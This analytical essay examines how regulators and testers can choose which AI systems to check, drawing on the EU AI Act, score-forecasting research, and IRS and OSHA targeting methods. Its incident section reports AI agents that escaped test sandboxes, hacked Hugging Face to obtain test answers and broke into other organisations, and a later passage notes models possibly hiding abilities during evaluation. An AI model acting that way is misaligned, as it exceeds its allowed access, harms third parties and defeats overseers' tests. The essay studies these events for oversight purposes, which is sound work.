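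The provider makes this judgement itself. It has to write down its assessment before releasing the system, give it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. According to the compliance guide *EU Database Registration Requirements*, the database is public, and authorities can reclassify a system that a provider has declared not to be high-risk. But a provider doesn't need anyone's approval before declaring itself exempt. Providers have the same incentive to choose a lower risk category that worried the Dutch auditors.

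In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration duty for these exempt systems, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records. Without that duty, outsiders would have had no list of the systems whose providers had used the exception. The final European Union text, adopted in July 2026, kept the duty and called registration crucial for public accountability, but removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the entry. The entry still states the system's purpose and which of the four conditions the provider relies on.

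The deletion removes the part of the entry that would have helped a tester most. Two providers may both write "preparatory task", and their entries will look alike even if only one has good reasons. National authorities can still obtain the full assessments, so they could request them for 100 randomly chosen entries and estimate how often registered providers misjudge their systems. That sample would not include providers that had wrongly failed to register.

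The amendments also make other documents harder to compare. Small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly larger, may now describe their high-risk systems on a simplified form, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A file from one of these companies may therefore be short because of the form rather than a lack of care.

### A hiring tool put through the test

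Suppose a company sells software that extracts qualifications, job titles and dates from CVs and arranges them in a table for a recruiter. Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment, including analysing and filtering applications, so the tool starts out as high-risk. According to an article on Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines base this classification on the tool's intended purpose, before anyone has used it, and human involvement doesn't change it. In New York, by contrast, whether the hiring law covers the same software depends on how much weight an employer gives its output.

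The company then looks for an exception. Arranging information applicants have supplied could count as a narrow procedural task, or as preparation for the recruiter's assessment. The table doesn't evaluate anyone, so the company can reasonably conclude that the tool involves no profiling. It writes down its reasons, registers the tool and starts selling it.

A year later, the company adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well each applicant fits the job. The score uses personal data to evaluate people, which is profiling, so the tool is now high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV. If the company advertises that the software finds the best candidates but leaves its old database entry unchanged, a tester can follow up on the contradiction.

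The original version could also do harm despite being correctly registered. If it often fails to read foreign diplomas and leaves the field blank, a recruiter who filters by qualification will reject those applicants without seeing their CVs. A tester could find this fault by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the country of the diploma. The fault might be missing from the company's written assessment, because the company may never have checked for it.

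The Act required final guidelines by February 2, 2026, but in July the Commission was still inviting comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft may leave less room for exceptions than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

None of these rules applies to hiring tools yet. The Omnibus moved the start for Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will cover high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a scoring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged to private employers, so a tester can't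 expect the database to cover older tools still in use.

### How the first inquiries began

Before its powers over general-purpose models applied, the Commission relied on developers to offer it access. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a cybersecurity model. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not gained access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

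The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 9, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the models used a previously unknown flaw in internal software to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on July 30 that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had internet access because of a faulty configuration at Irregular, the security company that ran the tests with Anthropic. They got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

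OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the hacks before disclosing them publicly, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On August 29, four weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

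For the second set, the signal was a missing summary. This was a better signal than a gap in a voluntary model card because the law requires the summary. Some of the companies may still have had a legitimate reason, since models released before August 2025 have a transitional period. The requests concern copyright and transparency, so they may show whether a company has published what it must, but not whether its model is dangerous.

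Incidents clearly prompted the later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. On October 9, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called a meeting of the scientific panel and spoke about agents that had escaped human control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office then wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on the panel's advice. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission thought what the companies had volunteered was insufficient.

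The Commission sent both companies more questions on November 6, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

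The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act. If it does, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

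### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies may have a strong defence, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, although it doesn't exempt tests in real-world conditions. Since the agents escaped during tests, some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply. The exemption serves a purpose, because developers have to run dangerous tests to find out what their models can do, and they might run fewer if every mishap brought a fine.

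A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The real-world exception gives that argument some support, since the agents attacked real companies. A developer could reply that it planned a simulated test and that an accident doesn't make the test a real-world one.

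The Commission has another argument that doesn't depend on where the test took place. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from developing those models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is easier to make for a model already on the EU market than for an unreleased one. OpenAI's attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so the exemption might protect the company for the unreleased model but not for Sol, depending on when Sol went on sale.

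Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, has argued that there is a case for reading the Act more widely, so that its rules can apply once a developer deploys a system internally, even if no customer ever uses it. If courts reject both this view and the Commission's, the AI Office could lose its authority over the period when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

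### Starting with files or with tests

Limited staff is a practical reason to start with files. The AI Office could write to more than 30 companies at once, but could hardly have evaluated all their models in the same month. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff, which suggests that lawmakers doubted it had them. Requests are also more proportionate for a company that has done nothing wrong. Answering questions takes a company less work than providing access to a model, and giving a regulator access to source code or an unrestricted cybersecurity model creates another place from which someone could steal it.

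Files also help the regulator decide what to test. A list of a developer's internal evaluations would show whether anyone had measured how often agents leave a sandbox, and under what conditions. Without it, the AI Office might repeat tests that the developer has already done well.

But the regulator can ask for a file only if it knows that the system exists and matters. For high-risk uses, that knowledge depends heavily on providers classifying their systems correctly and registering those they consider exempt. A provider can keep a system out of the database by honest mistake or by lying.

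The 2026 incidents show how late a regulator may learn of a problem with a general-purpose model. A safety report written before a test can't describe what went wrong during it, and Anthropic found its three incidents only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Assuming each incident occurred in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would have required a sample of about 89,000.

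An evaluation by the AI Office would probably have missed them too, unless it had reproduced the faulty configuration. For rare faults like these, the regulator needs the developer's logs and quick incident reports more than another safety report or a small test. As with medical devices, incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. They also depend on the developer noticing the problem. According to Virkkunen, other companies have had incidents too, but the first formal investigations are set to concern two that reported theirs.

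## Forecasting test results from written descriptions

The EU's AI Office can request far more files than it can follow up with tests, and independent testers likewise have more published documents than they can follow up. A language model could read them all and predict how each system would perform, so that testers run only the tests whose results are in doubt. Researchers have tried this with benchmark scores and with legal requirements. Others have asked the models to describe themselves instead of using the documents.

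### Predicting scores from a description of the test

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave language models a written description of an experiment and asked them to predict its score. Their collection, PRECOG, contains 767 results from published papers and covers 528 datasets. Each description covers the task, the origin of the data, the scoring method, anything that might make the task difficult and how the researchers prompted the model. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to choose a method for solving equations that look harder than they are. The forecast score was 32%, and the actual score was 21.7%.

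To keep the forecaster from looking up the answers, the researchers had a language model remove dataset names, scores and statistics from each description. A second pass rewrote the text and checked it again. People who examined 30 of the descriptions found no names or scores left. The forecaster could search for related papers, but the search tool blocked both the paper that reported the score and the paper that introduced the dataset. When the researchers tried GPT-5's own web search instead, about 70% of the dataset papers were identifiable.

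| Forecaster | Average error, in points out of 100 | Correlation with the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 14.0 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 without search | 14.7 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B, an open model, without search | 19.6 | 0.40 |
| Averaging the scores of similar descriptions | 19.9 | 0.30 |
| Predicting the overall average every time | 21.4 | none |

GPT-5's average error was about a third smaller than the average error from predicting the same number every time. On 140 of the descriptions, seven language-technology researchers had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 12.3 for GPT-5 with search.

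Some answers could still have leaked, because later papers often repeat earlier results and GPT-5 may have memorised some of them. Park and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 79 results from papers that appeared in September 2025, making each forecast before search engines had indexed the paper. The average error was again 14.0 points, against 25.5 for predicting the average, so leakage probably doesn't explain GPT-5's success. GPT-5's forecasts were also more accurate when its confidence was higher. Its error averaged 9.3 points on the 23 forecasts where it was more than 50% confident, which implies about 15.9 on the other 56.

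The study is less useful for choosing systems than these figures suggest. The descriptions are of tests, not of AI systems, and the 767 scores are from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was predicting which tasks those models would do badly on. A tester with fifty hiring tools and one test needs to know which tool would do worst, and the study didn't test whether GPT-5 could predict that.

More detailed documentation might make forecasts more accurate, but probably not by much. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models how much a proposed change to a machine-learning program would alter its score. The models saw the task, the program and its current score, and the exact change to the code. Over 269 changes, the best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change in score 82% of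 the time, and its forecasts explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). The three strongest models forecast less accurately when they weren't shown the code change, but most of these differences could be due to chance.

All five models also underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. A forecaster with incomplete information should be cautious in this way, but cautious forecasts tend to miss the unusually bad results that testers most want to find.

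### Predicting scores from other scores

A tester who wants to compare systems can get better forecasts from scores that developers have already published. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They built a method, BenchPress, to estimate the rest.

BenchPress starts from the average score, adjusts for the model's general strength and the benchmark's easiness, and then corrects for the kinds of task the model is good at. This works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In the largest groups of models that had all taken the same tests, two underlying factors, general ability and the kinds of task that suited each model, explained more than 90% of the variation between models.

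Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding half of each model's known scores. The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the estimates were closer than that. This isn't directly comparable with PRECOG's average error of 14.0, because a few very bad forecasts raise an average much more than a median. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time.

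GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points, lower than BenchPress's, when it was given the scores of five similar models and the real names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names, its error rose to 4.7 points. The names may have helped it recall published results, so anyone checking a forecaster of this kind should hide them.

Scores are harder to predict for a newly released model. For 27 such models, BenchPress was built using only older models and then given a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error because revealed scores count as forecasts with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are revealed, the median error over all 30 is the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 that BenchPress had to predict.

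Forecasts also become less accurate as the scores they are based on get older. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that, on a coding benchmark with new questions each month, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the latest available result was a year old rather than a month old.

### Using a forecast to choose a test

Testers can use forecasts to choose systems whose forecasts are uncertain or whose developers report a score far above the forecast. To interpret a gap between the reported score and the forecast, testers need to know how large a gap ordinary forecasting error could produce.

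Suppose BenchPress predicts a score of 70 for each of four systems, and the tester considers any score below 60 too low. Two of the predictions are among the 20% that BenchPress rates most reliable, for which Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median error of 1.83 points. The other two are for new models with one known score, for which the median error was 9.2 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation is the median error divided by 0.674, or about 2.7 points for the first pair and 13.6 for the second.

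| System | Developer's stated score | Forecast | Standard deviation | Stated score minus forecast, in standard deviations | Chance of a true score below 60, from the forecast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 70 | 2.7 | 4.4 | almost none |
| B | 82 | 70 | 13.6 | 0.9 | 23% |
| C | 71 | 70 | 2.7 | 0.4 | almost none |
| D | none | 70 | 13.6 | – | 23% |

A tester who can run only two tests should run them on A and D. The developers of A and B both state a score 12 points above the forecast, but a forecast as uncertain as B's would be at least 12 points too low about one time in five. Forecasting error is unlikely to explain A's gap, though not as unlikely as 4.4 standard deviations implies, because BenchPress makes large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. D may well be too weak, and its developer has offered no evidence that it isn't, while C can be tested later.

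Testing A may still show that the developer was right, since a model can be unusually good at one thing. Or the developer may have run the benchmark with different software or, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick, on a different version of the model.

Forecasts from text alone are too imprecise for this method. If PRECOG's errors were normally distributed, its average error of 14.0 points would mean a standard deviation of about 17.5, so a stated score would have to be 35 points above the forecast to be two standard deviations away. Even the 19-point gap between OpenAI's score for o1 and an outside researcher's would have fallen below that threshold.

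BenchPress's forecasts are precise enough to compare with developers' stated scores, but they are based largely on scores that developers publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the developers' share of the scores at about half in one place and four fifths in another. If every developer overstated scores by five points, a system that would really score 65 would have a stated score of 70 and a forecast of about 70, so comparing the two would not reveal the overstatement. The comparison can expose a developer who exaggerates more than others do, or only on one benchmark.

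Developers may commonly overstate how well their models perform. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. They concluded that about 88% of the model authors overstated performance in their model cards. A tester could reduce the problem by basing forecasts only on independent scores, but would have far fewer scores to use.

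Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score would reveal little about rare harmful behaviour. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks but deletes a customer's files in one task in a thousand, removing that fault would raise its score by at most 0.1 percentage points. BenchPress's median error is 46 times as large. General ability may also be a weaker guide to safety than to other things, since a safety benchmark is among the five, out of 133, with the weakest links to BenchPress's general-ability factor.

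### Automated reading of documentation

In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) use a language model to judge a system's documentation against the law, rather than to predict the system's test score. Their tool is meant for developers and small teams without lawyers. The user fills in a model card with 23 sections, including intended users, training data, performance for different groups and human oversight. Filling in the card took 12 practitioners an average of 28 minutes in a trial.

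PASTA divides each law into its articles and has Claude Sonnet 4 compare them with the sections of the card. For each pair, the model gives a score from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (a critical violation) and explains any problem. To save money, the tool skips pairs on unrelated topics, such as contact details and an article on risk assessment. PASTA reports a saving of 44.9%, but its counts fall from 4,907 pairs to 2,204, a saving of 55%.

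The five laws and proposals in the trial were the EU's AI Act and its data protection regulation, Canada's proposed AI act, California's privacy law and Colorado's AI act. Checking one card against all five took under two minutes and cost $2.93 on average. Running one model once on one agent benchmark costs roughly $500, which would cover checks of about 170 cards. The tester would also have to write the cards from what each developer had published, or persuade the developers to write them.

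To check PASTA's accuracy, the researchers paid three lawyers to score 324 pairs, each matching a section from one of three model cards with an article. The scoring took each lawyer almost nine hours on average. The rank correlation between PASTA's scores and the lawyers' median was 0.63 for how serious a violation was and 0.76 for the section's relevance to the article. PASTA came within one point of the lawyers' violation score in 94% of pairs.

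The 94% is weaker evidence than it looks because serious violations were uncommon. A tool that answered 0 every time would also be within a point whenever the lawyers gave a 0 or a 1. PASTA tended to score serious violations too low, and testers would most want to find those. The correlation of 0.63 is better evidence, especially since the lawyers agreed with one another only moderately.

The lawyers and PASTA assessed the same cards, so their agreement shows that PASTA interprets documents somewhat as a lawyer would, but not that the documents are true. If the card for a hiring tool states that a recruiter reviews every rejection, PASTA can compare that statement with the AI Act's rules on human oversight, but it can't detect whether the recruiter is approving 200 rejections a minute.

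Developers can also use PASTA to make a poor system look compliant. One participant in the trial said they might simply delete whatever the tool flagged. For $3 a run, a developer could keep editing the card until the scores improved, without changing the system. Testers who relied on these scores would be less likely to test systems from the developers who had edited most carefully. A tester can guard against this by using PASTA to find claims worth checking, such as the recruiter's reviews, and paying less attention to the total score.

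### Models' descriptions of themselves

Testers could also ask a language model about its own behaviour, which would give them a description that the developer didn't write. The most encouraging evidence comes from models that researchers have fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow set of examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to follow a pattern of behaviour without describing it in the training data. The models could still describe the pattern. For instance, a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure.

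The same paper cites Binder and colleagues (2025), who found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reliably produced a model's ability to describe its own behavior with a very small addition to its weights, but found that the ability was specific to one domain and did not always appear. A model that correctly describes its code as insecure may therefore be wrong about how it gives medical advice.

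Questionnaires about general traits work much less well. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave two questionnaires designed for people, one on personality and one on self-control, to 12 open models: six base models and the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 27 times, under different prompts and settings. The study reports that the models' answers did not reliably predict their behaviour.

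One possible explanation is that human personality traits don't suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with a 100-item questionnaire about traits on which language models actually differ. The researchers compared the answers with ratings by people and by other language models, and with measures that needed no rater. The gap between self-report and behavior remained for every trait except verbosity, which a tester can measure more easily by counting words. The researchers also warn that language models' ratings can agree with a model's self-description where people's ratings do not, so a tester who used only AI judges could wrongly conclude that the questionnaire worked.

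Another explanation is that the questions are too general. A person who values honesty in the abstract may still tell a white lie at a funeral. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) therefore turned each questionnaire statement into concrete situations and compared 25 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in those situations. Even though the situations closely matched the statements, the models' self-reported scores on the four traits frequently failed to predict how they ranked in behaviour, which is what matters to a tester choosing among systems.

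The timing of the questions may matter too. A model's answers might match its behaviour because both come from something stable in the model, or because the model is acting consistently with answers still in the conversation. Only a stable cause would help a tester, because ordinary users don't begin by giving the model a questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) separates the two explanations by measuring behaviour sometimes in the same conversation as the questions and sometimes in a new one. It also compares a broad personality test with a more specific questionnaire that correlates with people's behaviour at about 0.47. A correlation of that size would account for only about 22% of the variation in behaviour.

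Testers who use self-descriptions should therefore ask about specific behaviour, and test that behaviour in a separate conversation. A coding model's description of its own code as insecure is a good reason to test the code. A reassuring answer is much weaker evidence, because developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues also warn that a model able to describe its own behaviour may be better at hiding its abilities during an evaluation.

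## Tax and workplace inspection: methods for choosing whom to check

Taxpayers describe their own finances in a tax return, and auditors check whether the description is accurate. Tax agencies can audit only a small share of returns and choose them largely by their contents, much as an AI tester might choose systems by their model cards. But tax agencies also have years of audit results to check their choices against. Workplace inspectors have similar records, and researchers have used both sets of records to compare methods for choosing whom to check.

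### How the US tax agency chooses returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). Operational audits look for unpaid tax and focus on specific issues in a return. Research audits check a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year almost line by line. The IRS uses the random sample to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what Americans owe and what they pay. In 2019, it estimated the gap at $441 billion a year.

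The IRS uses a scoring system called DIF (discriminant function) to choose returns for operational audits. A return gets a high score if its figures suggest that an audit would lead to a significant correction. A high score makes an audit more likely, though other policy aims also affect the choice.

The IRS builds this score from the random audits and excludes operational ones. Suppose its auditors had examined only restaurants for several years. They would know a lot about which restaurants underpay, but they couldn't tell if landlords had started to underpay too. If restaurants underpay more than most businesses, an estimate of the tax gap based on those audits would also be too high.

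Random audits bother honest taxpayers and recover less money than targeted ones. Critics have pressed the IRS to run fewer of them. Henderson and colleagues, a team of academics and IRS staff, therefore asked whether a single set of audits could both recover tax and measure the tax gap.

### One set of audits for both purposes

They treated the choice of audits as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler can learn what a machine pays only by playing it, so they have to divide their money between machines that have paid well and machines they know little about. In the "structured" version, each result also helps to predict the results of similar machines. An audit of one dentist, for example, helps to predict the results of auditing other dentists.

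The team's method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows each year:

1. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, uses 500 items from each return to predict how large a correction an audit would make.
2. The method can select some of the returns with the highest predictions outright.
3. It rescales the predictions for the other returns. One setting controls how much the riskiest returns stand out. At a low setting all returns get nearly the same value, and at a high setting the riskiest get far more than the rest.
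4. It sorts these returns into groups with similar values.
5. It draws a group by lot, with a chance proportional to the group's average value, and then draws a return at random from that group. It repeats this until the year's audits are used up.
6. After the audits, it estimates the total underpayment and retrains the model on the new results.

The estimate uses a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952:

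estimated total = sum of (correction to each audited return / that return's chance of selection).

A return with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times, because it stands for itself and about nine similar returns that nobody audited. If every return has some chance of selection, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repeats, though any single estimate can be far off.

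Henderson and colleagues tried this on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result for every return the method could have picked. Each year the method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. It chose at random for the first two years, and after that it received each year's results with a delay, as the IRS does. The team repeated the test 20 times on different subsets of the returns.

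In the table, bias is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates.

| How the 600 returns were chosen | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions and a 10% random share, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
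| The same audits, estimate from the random share alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, best setting for recovery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, a steadier setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Every targeted method recovered more than three times as much as random selection. The differences among them are small enough to be due to chance. A tax return is therefore a very useful guide to which taxpayers to audit, at least for a model trained on the results of earlier audits.

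Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions gave a poor estimate of the tax gap. The estimates were consistently wrong by about the same amount, so an agency using this method would have had no sign of the error. Choosing 10% of audits at random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1% and reduced the tax recovered by about 5%.

Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because public agencies often need an estimate that is provably unbiased. A tester that doesn't need one might choose differently. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 10% for the model's estimate with a 10% random share, 15% for a fully random sample and 25% for the steadier setting of Adaptive Bin Sampling. But the model's estimate comes with no guarantee, and its bias could be much larger with other data.

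The team also tried favouring returns for which the model's predictions were uncertain. This led to more audits of people with high incomes but recovered no more tax. More audits can reduce uncertainty that arises because the model has seen few similar cases, but not uncertainty that arises because results vary among similar returns. An AI tester who favours systems with uncertain forecasts could likewise spend tests on uncertainty that testing can't reduce.

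These results come from a simulation that left out some of the agency's aims, including deterring tax evasion. The IRS was using this and related research to improve its audit selection, but Henderson and colleagues say the agency would not use any of these models directly.

### Choosing workplaces by their injury records

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million American workplaces. Together with state agencies, it can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, its largest programme of planned inspections relied on what employers reported about themselves. OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates of serious injury on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list.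 Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, so software selected some at random.

Because OSHA drew workplaces from the list by lottery, researchers could measure the effect of inspections by comparing those workplaces with the others on the list. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The paper then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces differently.

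| Workplaces chosen for inspection | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in the past four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest reduction from an inspection, predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times as many |

The first rule needs no machine learning and achieves three quarters of the third rule's improvement. Conversable Economist suggests it works well because injuries vary a lot from year to year. OSHA's lists used a single year's injury rate from two years earlier, so a normally safe factory could get onto a list after one bad accident. Four years of records are a better sign of a lasting problem.

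Two other differences probably contributed to the improvement. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, whereas the prediction models estimated the number of injuries, which favours large workplaces, where an inspection can protect more people. The alternative rules also always chose the top-ranked workplaces, while OSHA chose by lottery. Some of the improvement therefore comes from giving up the lottery, but these estimates were possible only because OSHA used one.

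The estimates are less certain than the multiples make them appear. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, reports that in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries, a 4% reduction that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That analysis probably understates the effect, because it covered four years instead of five and did not adjust for workplaces that were not drawn for inspection but received one later. But the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) also found no statistically significant effect. If inspections prevent few injuries, doubling that number through better targeting would still be a small gain.

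Estimates of the value of better targeting also differ. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers write that it could have prevented injuries to up to 16,000 workers over a decade and brought nearly $1 billion in social benefits. Their paper puts the benefits at up to $850 million. The lower figure matches their assumption that a serious injury costs society about $53,500, which comes to $856 million for 16,000 injuries.

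Choosing workplaces by injury rate depends on employers reporting injuries honestly. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argued that using injury rates alone led OSHA to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms with high rates that were following all the rules. The method also missed firms whose rates were low because they reported inaccurately or because dangerous conditions had not yet seriously hurt anyone. The article proposed looking at other warning signs, such as financial trouble and violations of unrelated rules.

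Besides past injuries, Johnson and colleagues' models used a workplace's industry and size, earlier inspections prompted by complaints, and a score for how promptly the firm paid its bills. An AI tester could similarly look beyond model cards to complaints about a company, its lawsuits and its security incidents.

### Companies that report their own violations

An employer that reports a high injury rate to OSHA is disclosing something unfavorable about itself, as is an AI developer that publishes a bad test result. Whether a tester should give that developer more or less attention depends partly on what such disclosures predict.

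Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied companies that reported their own violations to US environmental regulators. An Environmental Protection Agency policy allows lower penalties for companies that do this and commit to monitoring themselves. Regulators then inspected these companies less. The companies' compliance and environmental performance improved, so Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter scrutiny was justified.

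In an earlier version of the paper, Toffel and Short (2008) counted abnormal events that released toxic pollution at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. These events became less common at facilities that had reported themselves and already had a clean record. They found no such evidence for facilities with a worse record, and regulators didn't significantly reduce their inspections of those facilities. The published paper's abstract doesn't mention this difference.

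Toffel and Short explain the result with signalling theory. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if bad companies would lose more than they gain by sending it. Signing a code of conduct involves almost no effort or risk, so it reveals little. Reporting a violation is riskier, because it draws the regulator's attention to the company. For AI, an embarrassing published test result should therefore count for more than a page of safety principles.

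The studies show that companies improved after reporting themselves, but an AI tester needs to know whether a company that reports a fault has more or fewer other faults today. The companies also knew that a regulator could inspect them, and few AI developers face anything comparable. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short says that self-policing works under certain conditions, and that watching companies is more effective than warning them.

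Testers therefore shouldn't treat an admitted fault as a sign of other faults. They could even give lower priority to a developer that has admitted a fault and done well in earlier independent tests.

### A priority score for AI systems

IRS audits show why a tester shouldn't choose AI systems by the probability of a fault alone. Conversable Economist notes that the agency has audited many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, because their errors are easy to prove. Suppose the IRS instead audits ten people with incomes above $10 million, finds nothing in nine cases and recovers $500,000 in the tenth. Only 10% of these audits find an error, but they may still bring in far more money than auditing ten of the low-income claimants.

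An AI tester can allow for this by giving each system a score:

priority = (P × N × S × D) / C

P is the probability that the system has the fault, given its documents and any known incidents. N is the number of people exposed, S is how severe the harm would be, D is the probability that the test would detect the fault if it exists, and C is the cost of the test.

The next table applies the formula to three invented systems. It leaves out D because we assume the test would be equally good at detecting a fault in each system. A severity of 50 means the harm to each person would be 50 times as bad as at a severity of 1.

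| System | P | N | S | C | Priority | Priority without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer agent, undocumented | 0.25 | 10 million | 1 | 1 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Hospital tool, documented | 0.4 | 0.2 million | 50 | 2 | 2.0 million | 4.0 million |
| Hiring tool, undocumented | 0.5 | 0.05 million | 10 | 1 | 0.25 million | 0.25 million |

The consumer agent comes first, although it is the least likely of the three to have the fault. The hiring tool, which is the most likely, comes last, and its score would rise only to 0.5 million even if its documents proved it was faulty. When systems differ a hundredfold in how many people they affect, documents that double the estimated probability of a fault often won't change the order. They are more useful for choosing among systems with similar stakes, such as hiring tools with about the same number of applicants.

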